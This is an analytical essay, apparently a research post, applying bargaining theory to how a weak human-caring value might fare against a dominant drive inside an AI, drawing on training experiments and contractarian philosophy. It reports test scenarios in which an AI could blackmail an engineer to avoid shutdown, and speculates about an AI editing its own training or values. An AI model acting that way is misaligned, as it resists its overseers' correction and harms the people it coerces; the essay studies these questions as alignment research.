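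A drive might also really be stubborn. Training could leave an AI with a fixed habit of refusing to harm people, regardless of costs or offers. The main drive would gain nothing by threatening such a habit, and in a transparent mind it would know this in advance. A care drive that worked this way could therefore be safer from extortion, but it would also be worse at making deals, and the main drive might try to remove it instead of bargaining with it.

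### Bargaining rules that don't reward threats

In Nash's threat model, a party gains by finding better ways to hurt the other. According to the LessWrong post *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, each side in this kind of bargain maximises its own utility minus the other's, so destroying a unit of the other's utility is as good as gaining one.

The series goes on to propose an alternative called the ROSE value, short for "random-order surplus extraction". With two parties, it works as follows:

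1. A coin toss gives one party the initiative. It chooses an action on the assumption that the other will simply make the reply that is best for itself.
2. The party with the initiative pays the other just enough to choose the reply with the highest total payoff instead, and keeps the rest.
3. If some other joint plan has a still higher total, the party without the initiative can propose it and keep what it adds.
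4. Each party's value is its average payoff over the two possible results of the coin toss.

In the project example, suppose the wrecker has the initiative. If it goes along, the planner can get 5 by choosing version A, and the highest total is 6, so the wrecker keeps 1. If it ruins the project, it keeps nothing. When the planner has the initiative, it chooses version A and keeps 5. The ROSE value is therefore 1 for the wrecker and 5 for the planner, and the wrecker gains nothing from the threat that got it 2 extra in Nash's model.

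This is because unconditional harm cancels out. If the wrecker could destroy ten units of the planner's utility whatever the planner did, the value of the planner's best selfish reply and the highest total would both fall by ten. The gap between them, which is the amount the wrecker can extract, would stay the same.

Under this rule, a worse disagreement point matters only if it increases what one party could demand before the other preferred no deal. In the mind with one unit to spend and both fallbacks at zero, the main drive can already demand everything, so it gains nothing by threatening to torture people. The ROSE value treats the two parties equally, so each linear drive would get half. A natural way to add weights is to give the care drive the initiative 1 percent of the time, which makes its share 0.01 whatever the main drive threatens.

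A satiable care drive loses a lot from this protection. When the main drive has the initiative, it keeps everything, and when the care drive has it, people get all they need. On average the care drive is 1 percent satisfied, the same as when the fallback was a lottery over which drive decides. Nash's rule satisfied it completely because the main drive would lose so much in a deadlock, but the ROSE value excludes that loss along with the threats. At a weight of 0.01, a satiable care drive would be better off under Nash's rule unless it faced enormous threats.

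The ROSE value also has trouble with conditional threats, which hurt the other party only if it doesn't give in. These threats still work, but the threatener's reward is proportional to what it would gain by carrying out the threat, not to the harm it could do. If a party found a way to make itself 10 better off and the other 100 worse off, the other would pay it about 10 to hold back. If both parties became very good at conditional threats, whoever had the initiative could take nearly everything, and the result would be close to a coin toss. The theory has gaps too. The proof that this is the only solution with certain attractive properties covers a special case in which one party can do nothing but pay, and when the parties have no common currency, a single bargaining problem can have several ROSE solutions.

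Yudkowsky has suggested a simpler policy of refusing unfair offers just often enough that making them doesn't benefit the proposer. If two people are splitting 100 and one demands 60, the other accepts with a probability slightly below five sixths. The person demanding 60 then expects a little less than the 50 they could have had by proposing an equal split.

A satiable care drive could make this work while refusing very rarely. Suppose the main drive offers nothing for people. If a refusal would leave the main drive with nothing, the care drive would have to refuse only slightly more than once in 2.2 billion times to make that offer a losing one. If the main drive would lose only a millionth of the unit, the care drive would have to refuse about once in 2,200 times. The care drive's weight doesn't affect these numbers. But this works only if the care drive has the power to refuse, and the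 main drive responds to incentives and hasn't adopted the same policy to keep everything for itself.

Under other proposals, threats may still work, but carrying them out should do less damage. An agent could give its successor a *surrogate goal*, something harmless that the successor cares about slightly more than the agent's original goal. A threatener would then target the surrogate, and the successor would make the same concessions as before. If the care drive came to dread the destruction of some worthless object slightly more than harm to people, the main drive could threaten the object instead. This wouldn't increase the care drive's share, but if the talks failed, the main drive would destroy the object and leave the people alone.

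## Are bargaining weights set by training or by reasons?

So far we have assumed a weight for the care drive. People's survival can depend on whether that weight is a hundredth or a trillionth, so it matters what would set it in a real AI. Bargaining theorists have several accounts of where unequal weights come from, but these were developed for people and firms, and most are hard to apply to a trained network.

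### What a weight stands for

One account is patience. In the economist Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model, two parties take turns proposing how to divide one unit, and each round of delay makes any given share worth less to them. After one round, a share keeps a fraction δ₁ of its value for the first party and δ₂ for the second. A proposer offers the other party just enough that rejecting the offer and proposing in the next round would be no better. If x₁ and x₂ are what each party keeps when it proposes, then

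1 − x₁ = δ₂x₂ and 1 − x₂ = δ₁x₁

which gives x₁ = (1 − δ₂) / (1 − δ₁δ₂). With δ₁ at 0.9 and δ₂ at 0.8, the first party keeps about 0.71 when it proposes. As the rounds get shorter, it stops mattering who goes first. If the parties discount the future at rates r₁ and r₂, the first party's share approaches

r₂ / (r₁ + r₂)

The weighted Nash product gives the same share if both fallbacks are zero and this fraction is the first party's weight.

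On this account, a weight of 0.01 means that the care drive discounts delay 99 times as fast as the main drive. A drive that values existing people might well discount delay steeply, since a little under 1 percent of them die each year. Suppose each year of deadlock loses the care drive 1 percent of what it values, and loses the main drive, whose goals concern distant stars, only a billionth. The care drive's weight is then about one ten-millionth. That would still be enough for the satiable drive, which needs a weight of about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ when both fallbacks are zero.

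However, this explanation works only if the values bargain over time. If the mind merely acts as if its values had bargained, there are no rounds of offers, so patience can't set the weights.

A second account replaces impatience with the risk that talks break down. The formula stays the same, except that r₁ and r₂ are now the breakdown rates the two parties expect, and the party that expects the higher rate gets less. Two drives that share one model of the world would presumably expect the same rate, and so would have equal weights even if the care drive were weak.

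Kalai's replication result suggests a third account, in which a weight of 0.01 represents one bargainer among a hundred. A network might contain several copies of a value if it learned the value separately in many situations, but it is unclear how to count the copies. A thousand neurons that jointly represent concern for people would count as a thousand bargainers only if each could block a decision by itself.

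The fourth account comes from moral philosophy, where a theory's weight is the agent's credence in it. This applies fairly naturally to an AI that is unsure what matters, but not to one that is certain of its values and cares only a little about people.

Credence differs from the other three because it should respond to reasons. A good argument that human welfare matters should raise an agent's credence in theories on which it does. Such an argument wouldn't make a party more patient or add copies of it. It could change a party's fear of breakdown only if it gave evidence about how the talks were likely to go.

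### The case for a value does not enter the bargain

The standard theory has no other place for such an argument, since its only inputs are utilities, fallbacks and weights. If we replaced the care drive with a drive to collect stamps and kept all three the same, the bargain would give the stamp drive the same share as the care drive would have received.

*Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* argues that a fair planner often needs more information than the usual axioms allow. In an example it takes from Pearce, a planner must choose between two outcomes for five kindergarten children. Four prefer the first, which gives them 1,001 toys each, to the second, which gives them 1,000. The fifth child has a fatal illness that only the second outcome would cure. A planner who knew only which outcome each child preferred would probably side with the four.

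The paper's remedy is to look at how the children rank other conceivable outcomes, including ones that aren't available. These rankings show that four of the children have almost nothing at stake and the fifth has a great deal. But the rankings still measure only preferences. If the fifth child cared as intensely about the colour of the toys as about staying alive, the numbers and the decision would be the same.

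Under one of the paper's axioms, the planner also cannot consider whose preferences are whose, so everybody gets equal weight. That is reasonable for children or citizens, but there is no obvious reason to give a mind's weakest drive the same weight as its strongest. Reasons can affect the care drive's share only by changing its weight or its utility function before the bargain.

### Weights from reinforcement

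Shard theory is the most developed account of how training might produce bargaining values. The overview *Shard Theory* begins with a baby who happens to get a lollipop onto his tongue. The sugar sets off a hardwired reward circuit, which strengthens whatever computations were active just before. Some of these, such as reaching for bright red discs, helped him get the lollipop, while others produced random movements. The circuit is too crude to distinguish them, but over many rewards it is mostly the useful computations that gain strength. A *shard* is a computation strengthened in this way that steers behaviour in particular situations.

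According to the overview, shards grow by linking together, and the larger ones eventually become clever enough to negotiate. It predicts that training will leave many values in a mind, since anything that reliably coincided with reward would gain some strength. An AI rewarded for helping people might acquire some concern for those people, along with a liking for approval and finished tasks. The overview expresses hope that shards for human values would act as "our representatives on the inside", and adds that even a small fraction of the reachable universe would be a lot.

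If this is right, a value's weight depends on how often and how strongly reward reinforced it. The weight might also vary with the situation, because shards become active only in response to certain inputs. A shard that formed during conversations with people might stay inactive while the AI was planning a mine on Mercury.

Shards can also affect their own future strength. In the overview's example, somebody turns down a place at a prestigious law school because they expect it to make them more selfish. Their other shards still outweigh the selfish one, so they can keep it from being reinforced further. A care drive might protect itself similarly if the AI had some control over its own later training. But the main drive could do the same, and would usually have more influence over what the AI did.

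Shard theorists have not explained how the negotiation works. They describe planning as a kind of bidding, in which a shard for juice bids for plans that lead to juice. The size of a bid is a natural candidate for a bargaining weight. But if the mind adds up the bids and follows the plan with the highest total, it is maximising a sum, and a linear care drive with a small weight gets nothing. When a critic asked what happens between the early reflexes and the later negotiations, a proponent agreed that the theory had a substantial gap there. The proponent was also unsure in what ways shards are like agents. The overview says the theory will probably not work out.

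### Would training remove a very small weight?

Christiano expected that much of an AI's training would favour kindness, because developers reward AIs for treating people well and train them to imitate people, many of whom are kind. He also claimed that a tiny amount of kindness would survive selection, but that long training against kindness would remove it. These two claims seem to be in tension.

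Both claims can be true, depending on how the pressure changes as the weight shrinks. Suppose the care drive starts with a weight of 0.01, and the first training example in which kindness lowers reward cuts that weight by 0.1%. If every later example cuts it by the same percentage, the weight falls below 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ after about 17,000 examples, which is not many for a large training run.

But the pressure may weaken along with the value. In simple reinforcement learning, an AI has to act kindly before training can penalise it, and a weaker drive would make it act kindly less often. If the proportional cut shrinks in step with the weight, reaching the same level takes about 22 billion examples.

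Training could select against a satiable drive even though satisfying it takes less than a billionth of everything the AI will ever control, because much less is at stake in a training episode. If an episode rewards an AI for deceiving a customer, concern for that customer could make it lose the whole reward.

### When training is itself a bargain

One training method computes its updates as Nash bargains. *Multi-Task Learning as a Bargaining Game* (Navon, Shamsian and colleagues, 2022) applies it to networks that learn several tasks at once, such as detecting lanes and estimating free space for a self-driving car. At each step, every task has a *gradient*, the direction in which changing the network's parameters would improve that task fastest. These gradients often conflict. The usual method adds them up, so a task with a very large gradient can dominate the rest.

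In their method, Nash-MTL, the tasks bargain over each update:

1. The possible agreements are all updates up to a certain size.
2. A task's utility is the amount by which an update would improve it, estimated from its gradient.
3. If the tasks fail to agree, the network stays as it is, so every fallback is zero.
4. The algorithm chooses the update with the largest product of utilities.

The Nash-MTL solution is a weighted sum of the tasks' gradients. If G is the matrix with the gradients as its columns, the vector of coefficients α satisfies GᵀGα = 1/α, where 1/α takes the reciprocal of each coefficient. When the gradients are at right angles to one another, each coefficient is one divided by the length of its gradient, so every task contributes equally to the update. If one task's gradient is a thousand times longer than another's, simply adding them moves the network a thousand times as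 far in the first task's direction as in the second's, while Nash-MTL moves it equally far in both.

This follows from scale invariance, which Navon and colleagues call the only one of Nash's axioms that isn't natural in this setting. They defend it by its results. On a benchmark of molecular properties, networks trained on the sum of the losses did 177.6 percent worse on average than networks trained on one task each. Networks trained with Nash-MTL did 62.0 percent worse, and networks trained with a simpler method that only removed differences in scale did 77.8 percent worse. Most of the improvement therefore seems to have come from ignoring how large each task's losses were.

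If concern for people were one of the tasks, Nash-MTL would protect it well. Every update would have to help it at least slightly, however small its gradient, and the fallback would preserve whatever the network had already learned about caring for people. But the developers would have to include it as a separate task, whereas Christiano hoped kindness would arise by accident. *Auxiliary Learning as an Asymmetric Bargaining Game* (2023) describes a later version that gives the tasks unequal bargaining weights, learned from how much each task helps with a main one. A care drive weighted this way would count only to the extent that it helped with the main task.

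The bargain also ends when training does, because the tasks bargain over how to change the network. There is no particular reason to expect the finished network to resolve its own conflicts in the same way.

### What happens when developers change the training

Most training doesn't involve explicit bargaining, so we need experiments to find out how it affects the priority of one value over another. Evidence from current language models shows fairly clearly that training can change these priorities a lot, though not always in the ways developers intended.

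*Value Drifts* (2025) tracked values through *post-training*, the stages that turn a model that predicts text into an assistant. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, largely set its values. Later training on pairs of better and worse answers barely changed those values when it used popular datasets, because the two answers in a pair usually expressed similar values. When the researchers built pairs whose values differed more sharply, this later training could override the values set by fine-tuning.

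In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) directly varied the mixture of values in the training data. They took survey questions on which two groups of Americans disagreed, such as Democrats and Republicans, and built 11 training sets in which one group's opinions made up from 0 to 100 percent of the answers. They then trained three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters with five sequences of training methods.

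When the models answered directly, all five sequences over-represented the majority's answers on questions that the training had covered. A group that supplied 30 percent of the training answers got less than 30 percent of the model's agreement. When the models reasoned before answering, agreement with each group roughly matched its share of the training answers. In terms of the rules for moral uncertainty, direct answering moved partway towards "my favourite theory", and reasoning came close to a proportional split.

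This is mildly encouraging for a minority value in a mind that thinks before it acts. However, these models learned from reasoning that another model had written, so the result doesn't show what they would conclude by reflecting on their own values. The smallest minority in the experiment was also 10 percent, far more than a billionth.

Other results suggest that a model's answers may not show how firmly it holds a value. The researchers trained some models to favour one party and then the other. When they scaled down the effect of the last round of training, models that had switched from Republican to Democratic answers reversed 59 percent of their Democratic answers, compared with 1 percent for models that had leaned Democratic throughout. So an AI could appear to have lost a value that later training had only suppressed, or appear to have a value that would be easy to remove.

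They also had these models answer maths and general-knowledge questions, then trained smaller models on the answers. The smaller models picked up the larger ones' political leanings, although the training data contained no explicit political questions. Reasons can hardly have played a part, since nobody had given the smaller models an argument for either side.

In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) measured how training a model on one value affects its other values. They started with 66 values from Anthropic's document on how its Claude models should behave. They trained four base models on 49 of these values, one value at a time, and tested each resulting model on 11,188 scenarios in which two values recommend different actions. Their score is the fraction of the possible change that happened. For example, a model that followed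 a value in 60 percent of that value's conflicts before training and 80 percent afterwards scores 0.5, because it gained 20 of a possible 40 percentage points.

Training a model on one value shifted many of its other values. The similarity between two values' descriptions barely predicted the effect that training on one had on the other (a correlation of 0.05). The similarity between the model's internal activations when it applied the two values was a much better predictor (0.45). A care drive could therefore gain or lose weight because developers were trying to teach something else, and they might not be able to tell in advance by reading their own list of principles.

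The low correlation is weak evidence that reasons have little to do with these shifts, because the researchers compared descriptions by how similar their wording and meaning were. Two values can have very different descriptions even when one gives a good reason for holding the other.

They also trained models on 64 sets of six values, then inserted text that went against those values into the models' responses. Models whose values had more similar internal representations were more likely to return to those values (correlation 0.43). A value that fits well with the rest of a mind may therefore be harder to dislodge, which would leave a care drive that has little in common with the main drive more vulnerable.

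We don't yet know whether a network contains anything like a bargaining weight. *The Value Axis* (2026) describes a direction in a model's activations that seems to track how well things are going. The researchers trained 50 models to pick a particular word over three or four others. The preferred word scored highest on this axis in 21 percent of trials before training, which is about chance, and in 36.2 percent afterwards. Training therefore modestly raised a preference on what looks like a general internal scale. If advanced AIs score everything on one scale like this, a value might lose simply because it is weak.

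Deployed models also differ in their priorities. Anthropic reports that models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI showed distinct patterns when answering more than 300,000 queries about value trade-offs. This fits the view that training sets the bargaining weights, but the developers' methods differ in so many ways that we can't tell which differences produced the patterns.

### Could a mind reason its way to different weights?

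Even if training sets the initial weights, a mind that reflects on its values might revise those weights. It could ask which values it has good reasons to hold and give those values more weight. People seem to do this when an argument convinces them to care more about animals or distant strangers.

Quintin Pope, a shard theory researcher, allowed for something similar on the podcast AXRP. He thinks rewards and prediction errors mainly drive human learning, but that people endorse some of the resulting preferences more than others. Somebody might happily take a pill that made them better at JavaScript than at Python, but want to remain a good person. Pope attributes this partly to feedback from others and partly to people applying their learned preferences to those preferences themselves.

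How far reflection could move a weight depends on what kind of thing the weight is. If it is a credence, arguments can move it a long way. Suppose an AI starts with 1 percent credence that human welfare matters. It then hears an argument that it thinks is nine times as likely to seem sound if human welfare matters as if it doesn't. Its credence rises to about 8 percent. If it had started at a trillionth, three independent arguments of that strength would raise its credence at least to the level the satiable drive needs, assuming fallbacks of zero. Lowering a credence of 1 percent below that level would take eight equally strong opposing arguments. Critch's shifting weights follow the same arithmetic, but respond to successful predictions rather than arguments.

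If the AI is certain about its values, reflection can't change its credence in them and has to work through consistency instead. An AI that cared about other AIs might notice that its reasons for caring applied equally to people. It might also dismiss its concern for people as an accident of what its developers rewarded, but training also produced its main drive, so the same objection would apply to that drive. If the AI discounted both drives equally, their relative weights would stay the same.

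A higher weight might not help people either, if the reasoning changed what the drive was for. An AI could decide that caring only about existing humans was arbitrary, and start to value welfare in general. Its care drive might then become stronger but no longer favor keeping current people alive when the same resources could support many more happy beings. The drive would also have become less satiable and closer to linear in resources.

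The shard theory overview describes reflection as bargaining among shards, even when it looks like testing moral theories against intuitions. Shards that are good at negotiating look for a single policy that suits each of them in the situations it cares about, and their existing strengths decide how much each gets. On this view, arguments would help the mind find better deals without changing the shards' bargaining weights.

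The main objection to a purely reason-based view is that something in the mind has to make it respond to reasons. A mind revises its values to make them consistent only if it already gives some weight to consistency, and that disposition presumably came from training too. This is a good objection to the idea that reflection could start from nothing, but it doesn't show that training determines where reflection ends. Training also gives an AI its ability to do arithmetic, but the answer to a sum depends on the numbers. The disagreement is over whether questions about what matters have answers in the sense that sums do. If they don't, two minds could reason equally well and still end up with very different weights.

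### Explaining principles compared with showing behaviour

Researchers have begun to test whether models learn more from reasons than from examples of good behaviour. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different kinds of data and measured how often it misbehaved across three tests. The tests used fictional scenarios in which an AI could pursue its goal by doing something unethical, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown.

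| Training data | Approximate amount | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | none | 22% |
| Examples of an AI behaving well in similar scenarios | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar examples that also give ethical reasons | 30 million tokens | 3% |
| A larger set of examples with reasons | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | 1% or less |

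The advice data is the most interesting because the user faces the dilemma and the AI only discusses what to do. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. When the researchers did not have Claude rewrite each answer to fit Anthropic's principles, the rate was 19 percent.

These large differences suggest that a value is more likely to win a conflict if the model has learned reasons for it. But training adjusted the model's parameters to produce similar text; the model did not weigh the reasons and find them convincing. The same process would run the same way on bad arguments. Comparing sound arguments with equally fluent unsound ones would help separate the effect of good reasons from the effect of more detailed training data.

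Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) found explanations much less effective in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*. They invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading ships, and trained a model on 190 million tokens of documents about a charter for assigning them fairly. They then trained it on 8,192 examples of assignments in which the fair choice was also the cheapest. When they later tested it on cases where the fair choice was not the cheapest, it followed the charter 90 percent of the time.

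Next they changed 164 of those examples (2 percent) so that the AI picked the cheaper crew against the charter. The model trained on this version followed the charter only 13 percent of the time. In conversation, it endorsed the charter about as often as before. It had also become sensitive to price, abandoning the charter more often as the fair choice got more expensive.

The result is less strange given that the other 98 percent of the examples fitted both motives equally well, so they gave the model no reason to prefer either. The examples that did separate the motives all favoured profit. For a care drive, this suggests that a few training episodes in which an AI profits from ignoring people could outweigh many documents about why people matter.

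Baines and colleagues also tried replacing the example assignments with reinforcement learning. A model that reasoned before choosing sometimes quoted the charter, used it to narrow the options, and then picked the cheaper crew anyway. The researchers couldn't tell whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them. Either way, having the reasons in view was not enough to make the model act on them.

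Their experiments used a simple fictional setting and usually only one training run per condition. They also expect AI companies to have better methods than the public ones they used. Other results on whether such lessons last are mixed. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of training on documents about Claude's principles survived later reinforcement learning, while researchers at OpenAI found that the effects of similar training tended to disappear during later reasoning training.

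Explanations are not always necessary, either. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, rewarded models for showing beneficial traits in realistic scenarios. The models improved on dozens of benchmarks, including in areas the training had not covered, and the gains held up under adversarial pressure. Reinforcement can evidently teach something more general than a list of approved actions.

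In all these experiments, people chose the values and training changed the model. None of the models examined its own values at length and then changed its priorities because of what it concluded. A far more capable AI might do that, and might also choose its own training data or edit its own parameters. The experiments therefore provide some evidence about the bargaining weights such an AI would start with, but very little about which ones it would decide to keep.

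They do suggest that such an AI might have an inconsistency to resolve. *Self-CTRL* (2026) notes that language models often fail to follow the principles they state, and describes training them to be consistent by changing either their behaviour to fit their principles or their explanations to fit their behaviour. Either method could be used on an AI that talked about people as if they mattered a great deal but acted as if they mattered very little. Changing its behaviour would raise the care drive's weight, while changing its explanations would leave the weight where it was and remove the AI's main reason to raise it.

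## Does a value with no leverage get any share?

Bargaining weights, whatever sets them, only determine how the drives divide the surplus. If the main drive could secure everything by itself, there would be no surplus, and Nash's rule would give the care drive nothing at any weight. Any other rule that meets one very weak condition, even a fairer one, has the same result, so a powerless value has to get its share in some other way.

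### Two ways to have no leverage

A drive can lack leverage because its bargaining weight is zero or because the main drive needs nothing from it. Zero weight may be harmless, but having nothing the main drive needs usually isn't.

With a weight of zero, the care drive's gain drops out of the Nash product. The mind then does whatever is best for the main drive, as long as the care drive ends up no worse off than its fallback. People who can only accept or reject a final offer are in the same position. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* describes two soldiers who each get a utility of 1 if they don't cooperate. If one can make a single take-it-or-leave-it claim, he does best by leaving the other with 1.00001.

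The fallback can still be good for a value with no leverage. If people would stay alive while the drives were deadlocked, a care drive that needs only their survival would be fully satisfied, even with no bargaining weight.

In the second case, the main drive's fallback is already the best outcome it could have. Nearly all bargaining rules satisfy the condition that Narahari calls individual rationality, so neither party ends up below its fallback. The zero share follows in three steps:

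1. The main drive gets at least its fallback.
2. Nothing the mind could do would give the main drive more than that, so it gets exactly its fallback.
3. The main drive's utility is 1 − x, where x is the amount spent on humans, and this reaches its maximum only when x is zero.

This argument doesn't depend on weights, so even a care drive with a weight of 0.99 would get nothing. Lotteries don't help either, because any chance of spending something on humans would lower the main drive's expected utility below 1.

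A care drive with no leverage would get a share only if helping people took nothing from the main drive. If the main drive had no use for the Earth or its sunlight, an efficient rule would leave them to the care drive. But by Yudkowsky's figure, leaving people their sunlight would still take a tiny amount of resources from the main drive. A satiable main drive might have resources to spare, although it could still use them to make its own success slightly more certain.

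The same reasoning limits the care drive's share when the main drive would lose only a little without an agreement. If that loss is a millionth of the unit, no individually rational rule can give the care drive more than a millionth.

### Would a more generous rule help?

Economists have proposed several alternatives to Nash's rule, and two of them look promising for a weak party. The *Kalai–Smorodinsky rule*, which Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky published in 1975, selects the outcome on the Pareto frontier that gives each party the same fraction of the most it could get. In the earlier example, where two equal parties were dividing 100 but the second could get at most 50, Nash's rule still split it 50–50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives the first about 67 and the second about 33, because the second's maximum is half the first's.

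The *egalitarian rule* gives both parties equal gains, so it needs a common unit for their utilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021) describes a more general proportional rule, in which the gains match some independent measure of what is fair.

Both rules are generous to a cheap, satiable value when neither drive gets anything without agreement. The satiable drive's utility is x / k until it has the k it needs, so both rules require

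1 − x = x / k, so x = k / (1 + k)

If k is Yudkowsky's sunlight figure, people get all but about half a billionth of what they need.

The care drive gets such a large share because this rule weights the drives equally. If we gave the care drive a weight of 0.01, so that it gained only 1 for every 99 that the main drive gained, it would end up about 1 percent satisfied. Nash's rule with the same weight would satisfy it completely.

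The egalitarian rule also gives a drive less the more strongly it values what it stands to gain. If people's survival counted for a thousand times as much as everything the main drive could gain, the care drive would get only about a thousandth of k, because that would already give it as large a gain as the main drive's.

The table shows how satisfied the satiable drive would be as the main drive depended on it less. The care drive's fallback is zero, and its weight of 0.01 applies only to Nash's rule.

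| What the main drive would lose without agreement | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| A millionth | 100% | 99.96% | 0.0001% |
| A billionth | 2.2% | 69% | 0.0000001% |
| Nothing | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule does much better for the care drive than the other rules when the main drive would lose only a billionth, but it too gives the care drive nothing in the last row. The egalitarian rule does badly much sooner because it doesn't let the care drive gain more than the main drive, which has very little to gain. In its simplest form, the egalitarian rule would leave people with nothing even if helping them took nothing from the main drive.

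### The same problem among people

Political philosophers have a version of this problem because some people can neither contribute to a society nor threaten it. In *Of Justice*, a section of his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume imagined rational creatures living among us who were too weak to resist anything we did to them. He thought that the "laws of humanity" would require us to treat them gently, but that justice would not restrain us, they could own nothing, and only our compassion and kindness would protect them.

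Hume thought this was plainly our situation with animals. He also wrote that Europeans had been tempted to see themselves as similarly superior to Native Americans, and had abandoned humanity as well as justice in dealing with them. He thought women usually escaped this fate, despite men's greater combined strength, because they could charm individual men into breaking ranks, which in bargaining terms gave them some leverage.

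Hume's remedy, that weak people can hope for compassion from the strong, is harder to apply inside an AI's mind. There the weak party is the care drive, which is itself the compassion. For the remedy to give it a share, the rest of the mind would need a second source of concern.

David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) tries to derive morality from bargaining among rational, self-interested people. His bargaining rule is the same as Kalai and Smorodinsky's when there are two parties. He also argues that rational people will keep fair agreements even when they could gain by cheating, but only if they expect others to do the same and they benefit from everyone's restraint. A main drive that needs nothing from the care drive doesn't benefit from its restraint, so it fails the second condition. Gauthier accepted that his theory excludes some beings, writing that animals, the unborn and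 people with severe congenital disabilities "fall beyond the pale of a morality tied to mutuality."

Braithwaite (1955), in *Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher*, had earlier used game theory to settle a dispute between two neighbours. Luke plays classical piano and Matthew plays jazz trumpet, and each disturbs the other. Each would most like to play alone, but the worst outcome for Luke is both playing at once, while for Matthew it is silence. A complete breakdown, with both of them playing, is therefore worse for Luke.

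Suppes (1958) outlines Braithwaite's method in his *Review of Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher*. Braithwaite first finds the relative advantage each musician could secure in a purely competitive game. He then moves both to the best outcome that preserves this advantage. Matthew gets 26 evenings and Luke 17. Braithwaite uses the geometry of a parabola to justify how he compares the two men's utilities, but Suppes doubted this would do much to persuade the musicians.

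Other rules favour Matthew even more. The Stanford Encyclopedia scales both men's utilities from 0 to 1. Suppose Matthew plays alone on a fraction p of the evenings and Luke plays alone on the rest. Compared with the breakdown outcome, Luke gains 1 − p/2 and Matthew gains (1 + 7p)/9. Nash's rule maximises the product of these gains, which happens when p is 13/14, so Luke plays on only one evening in 14. Under Gauthier's rule, Matthew plays on 7 evenings in every 11.

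Rawls (1958), in *Justice as Fairness*, objected that Matthew gets more evenings only because he minds the noise less. He then changed the example so that Matthew plays drums, Luke plays the violin, and Matthew doesn't care whether Luke plays. Matthew can now have his best outcome without Luke's agreement, so on Braithwaite's analysis it is fair for him to play as often as he likes. Rawls rejected this result, writing that "To each according to his threat is hardly the principle of fairness". A care drive with no leverage is in Luke's position.

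This is a convincing objection to Braithwaite's account of fairness, but it doesn't show that an AI would do anything different. Rawls said explicitly that he was not criticising game theory as an account of how rational, amoral egoists might behave. If an AI's drives resemble such egoists, the zero share would be unfair but still a good prediction. Rawls's own 1958 theory also assumed that people were equal enough in power that none could normally dominate the rest, so it doesn't cover a value with no leverage.

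### How contractarians reply

Contractarians, who derive morality or justice from agreement, have several replies. The simplest is that justice is only part of morality. Sugden (2021), in *Hume's Theory of Justice and Vanderschraaf's Vulnerability Objection*, argues that Hume considered duties of humanity as binding as duties of justice. A father's duty to care for his children doesn't depend on what they can offer him. Sugden also notes that the law in Hume's Britain required every parish to support its destitute inhabitants.

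The philosopher Peter Vanderschraaf offers another reply, adapting a game that Sugden invented. In Sugden's version, one worker at a time falls sick and the others decide whether to contribute to a collection. Workers who refuse lose their good standing, and nobody has to help them if they fall sick before they have contributed again. If the game is likely to continue for long enough, everybody has a selfish reason to contribute. Vanderschraaf adds people who can never contribute but are always in good standing. As long as there aren't too many of them, the workers still have a selfish reason to support them, because a worker who refused could no longer count on help when sick.

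Several large drives in one mind could support a powerless care drive in the same way, if each expected the others to punish it for refusing. But a rule that excluded the care drive would be just as stable and would require less of each large drive. According to the 2021 encyclopedia entry, punishment can potentially stabilise any norm, so Vanderschraaf's game explains how a generous rule could last but not why the drives would adopt it. Sugden similarly objects that two self-interested people would never start such an arrangement if one of them could not give aid, so he doubts that it counts as mutual advantage.

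Sugden prefers a psychological explanation, based on Hume's remark that a general rule "reaches beyond those instances, from which it arose". People who are used to the rule that everyone who is well should contribute can easily come to think that everyone who is well should contribute *if they can*. An AI might similarly learn a habit of compromise among its useful drives and extend it to a drive that has nothing to offer. But a mind that examined its habits carefully might stop extending it to that drive, especially if doing so required any sacrifice.

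### If the main drive shares the concern

A powerless care drive could be satisfied if the main drive happened to favor some of the same outcomes. This is consistent with the zero-share result, because the main drive's best outcome would then include something for people.

Very little shared concern would be enough. Suppose the main drive gains an extra utility of b when people have all they need, and proportionately less when they have part of it. Its utility is then

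1 − x + b × x / k

which rises with x whenever b is greater than k. With Yudkowsky's figure, the main drive would leave people their sunlight if doing so were worth more than about half a billionth of everything else it could have.

For this to happen, the mind would need some reason other than the care drive to keep people alive. It might be curious about people, dislike destroying complicated things, or want to keep its promises. Christiano's argument that messy minds have many chances to be kind somewhat supports this. But Soares's objection applies here too, since an AI that was merely curious about people might keep them in conditions they would hate.

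Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) gives reasons to be cautious about relying on the concern of the powerful. Much past progress against discrimination and cruelty happened because the victims protested, went on strike and built movements. Chickens can't do any of this, and people slaughter about 200 million of them a day. Many people care about chickens at least a little, so this looks like evidence that weak concern can fail to protect the powerless. The analogy is imperfect, because people get cheap food from chickens, while a very capable AI might get almost nothing from harming people.

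Reflection might make the AI's main drive more favourable to people. Forethought distinguishes wanting particular things that one believes are good from wanting to do *whatever* is good. An AI with the second kind of motive could start protecting people because an argument convinced it that their welfare mattered. But Forethought doubts that minds with different starting points would reach the same moral conclusions, even with superintelligent advice. It compares them to people who set out from the same place in slightly different directions and are close together after 10 metres but far apart after 100 miles.

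Developers could try to give an AI several independent reasons to protect people, so that human survival doesn't depend on a single drive. But training an AI on one value can shift its other values in ways that are hard to predict.

### If fallbacks depend on entitlement

The zero-share result assumes that the main drive's fallback is what it could get alone. A mind could instead set each drive's fallback at what that drive is entitled to. Under Kaczmarek and colleagues' property-rights rule, for example, the care drive would keep its own budget even if the main drive could take the whole unit.

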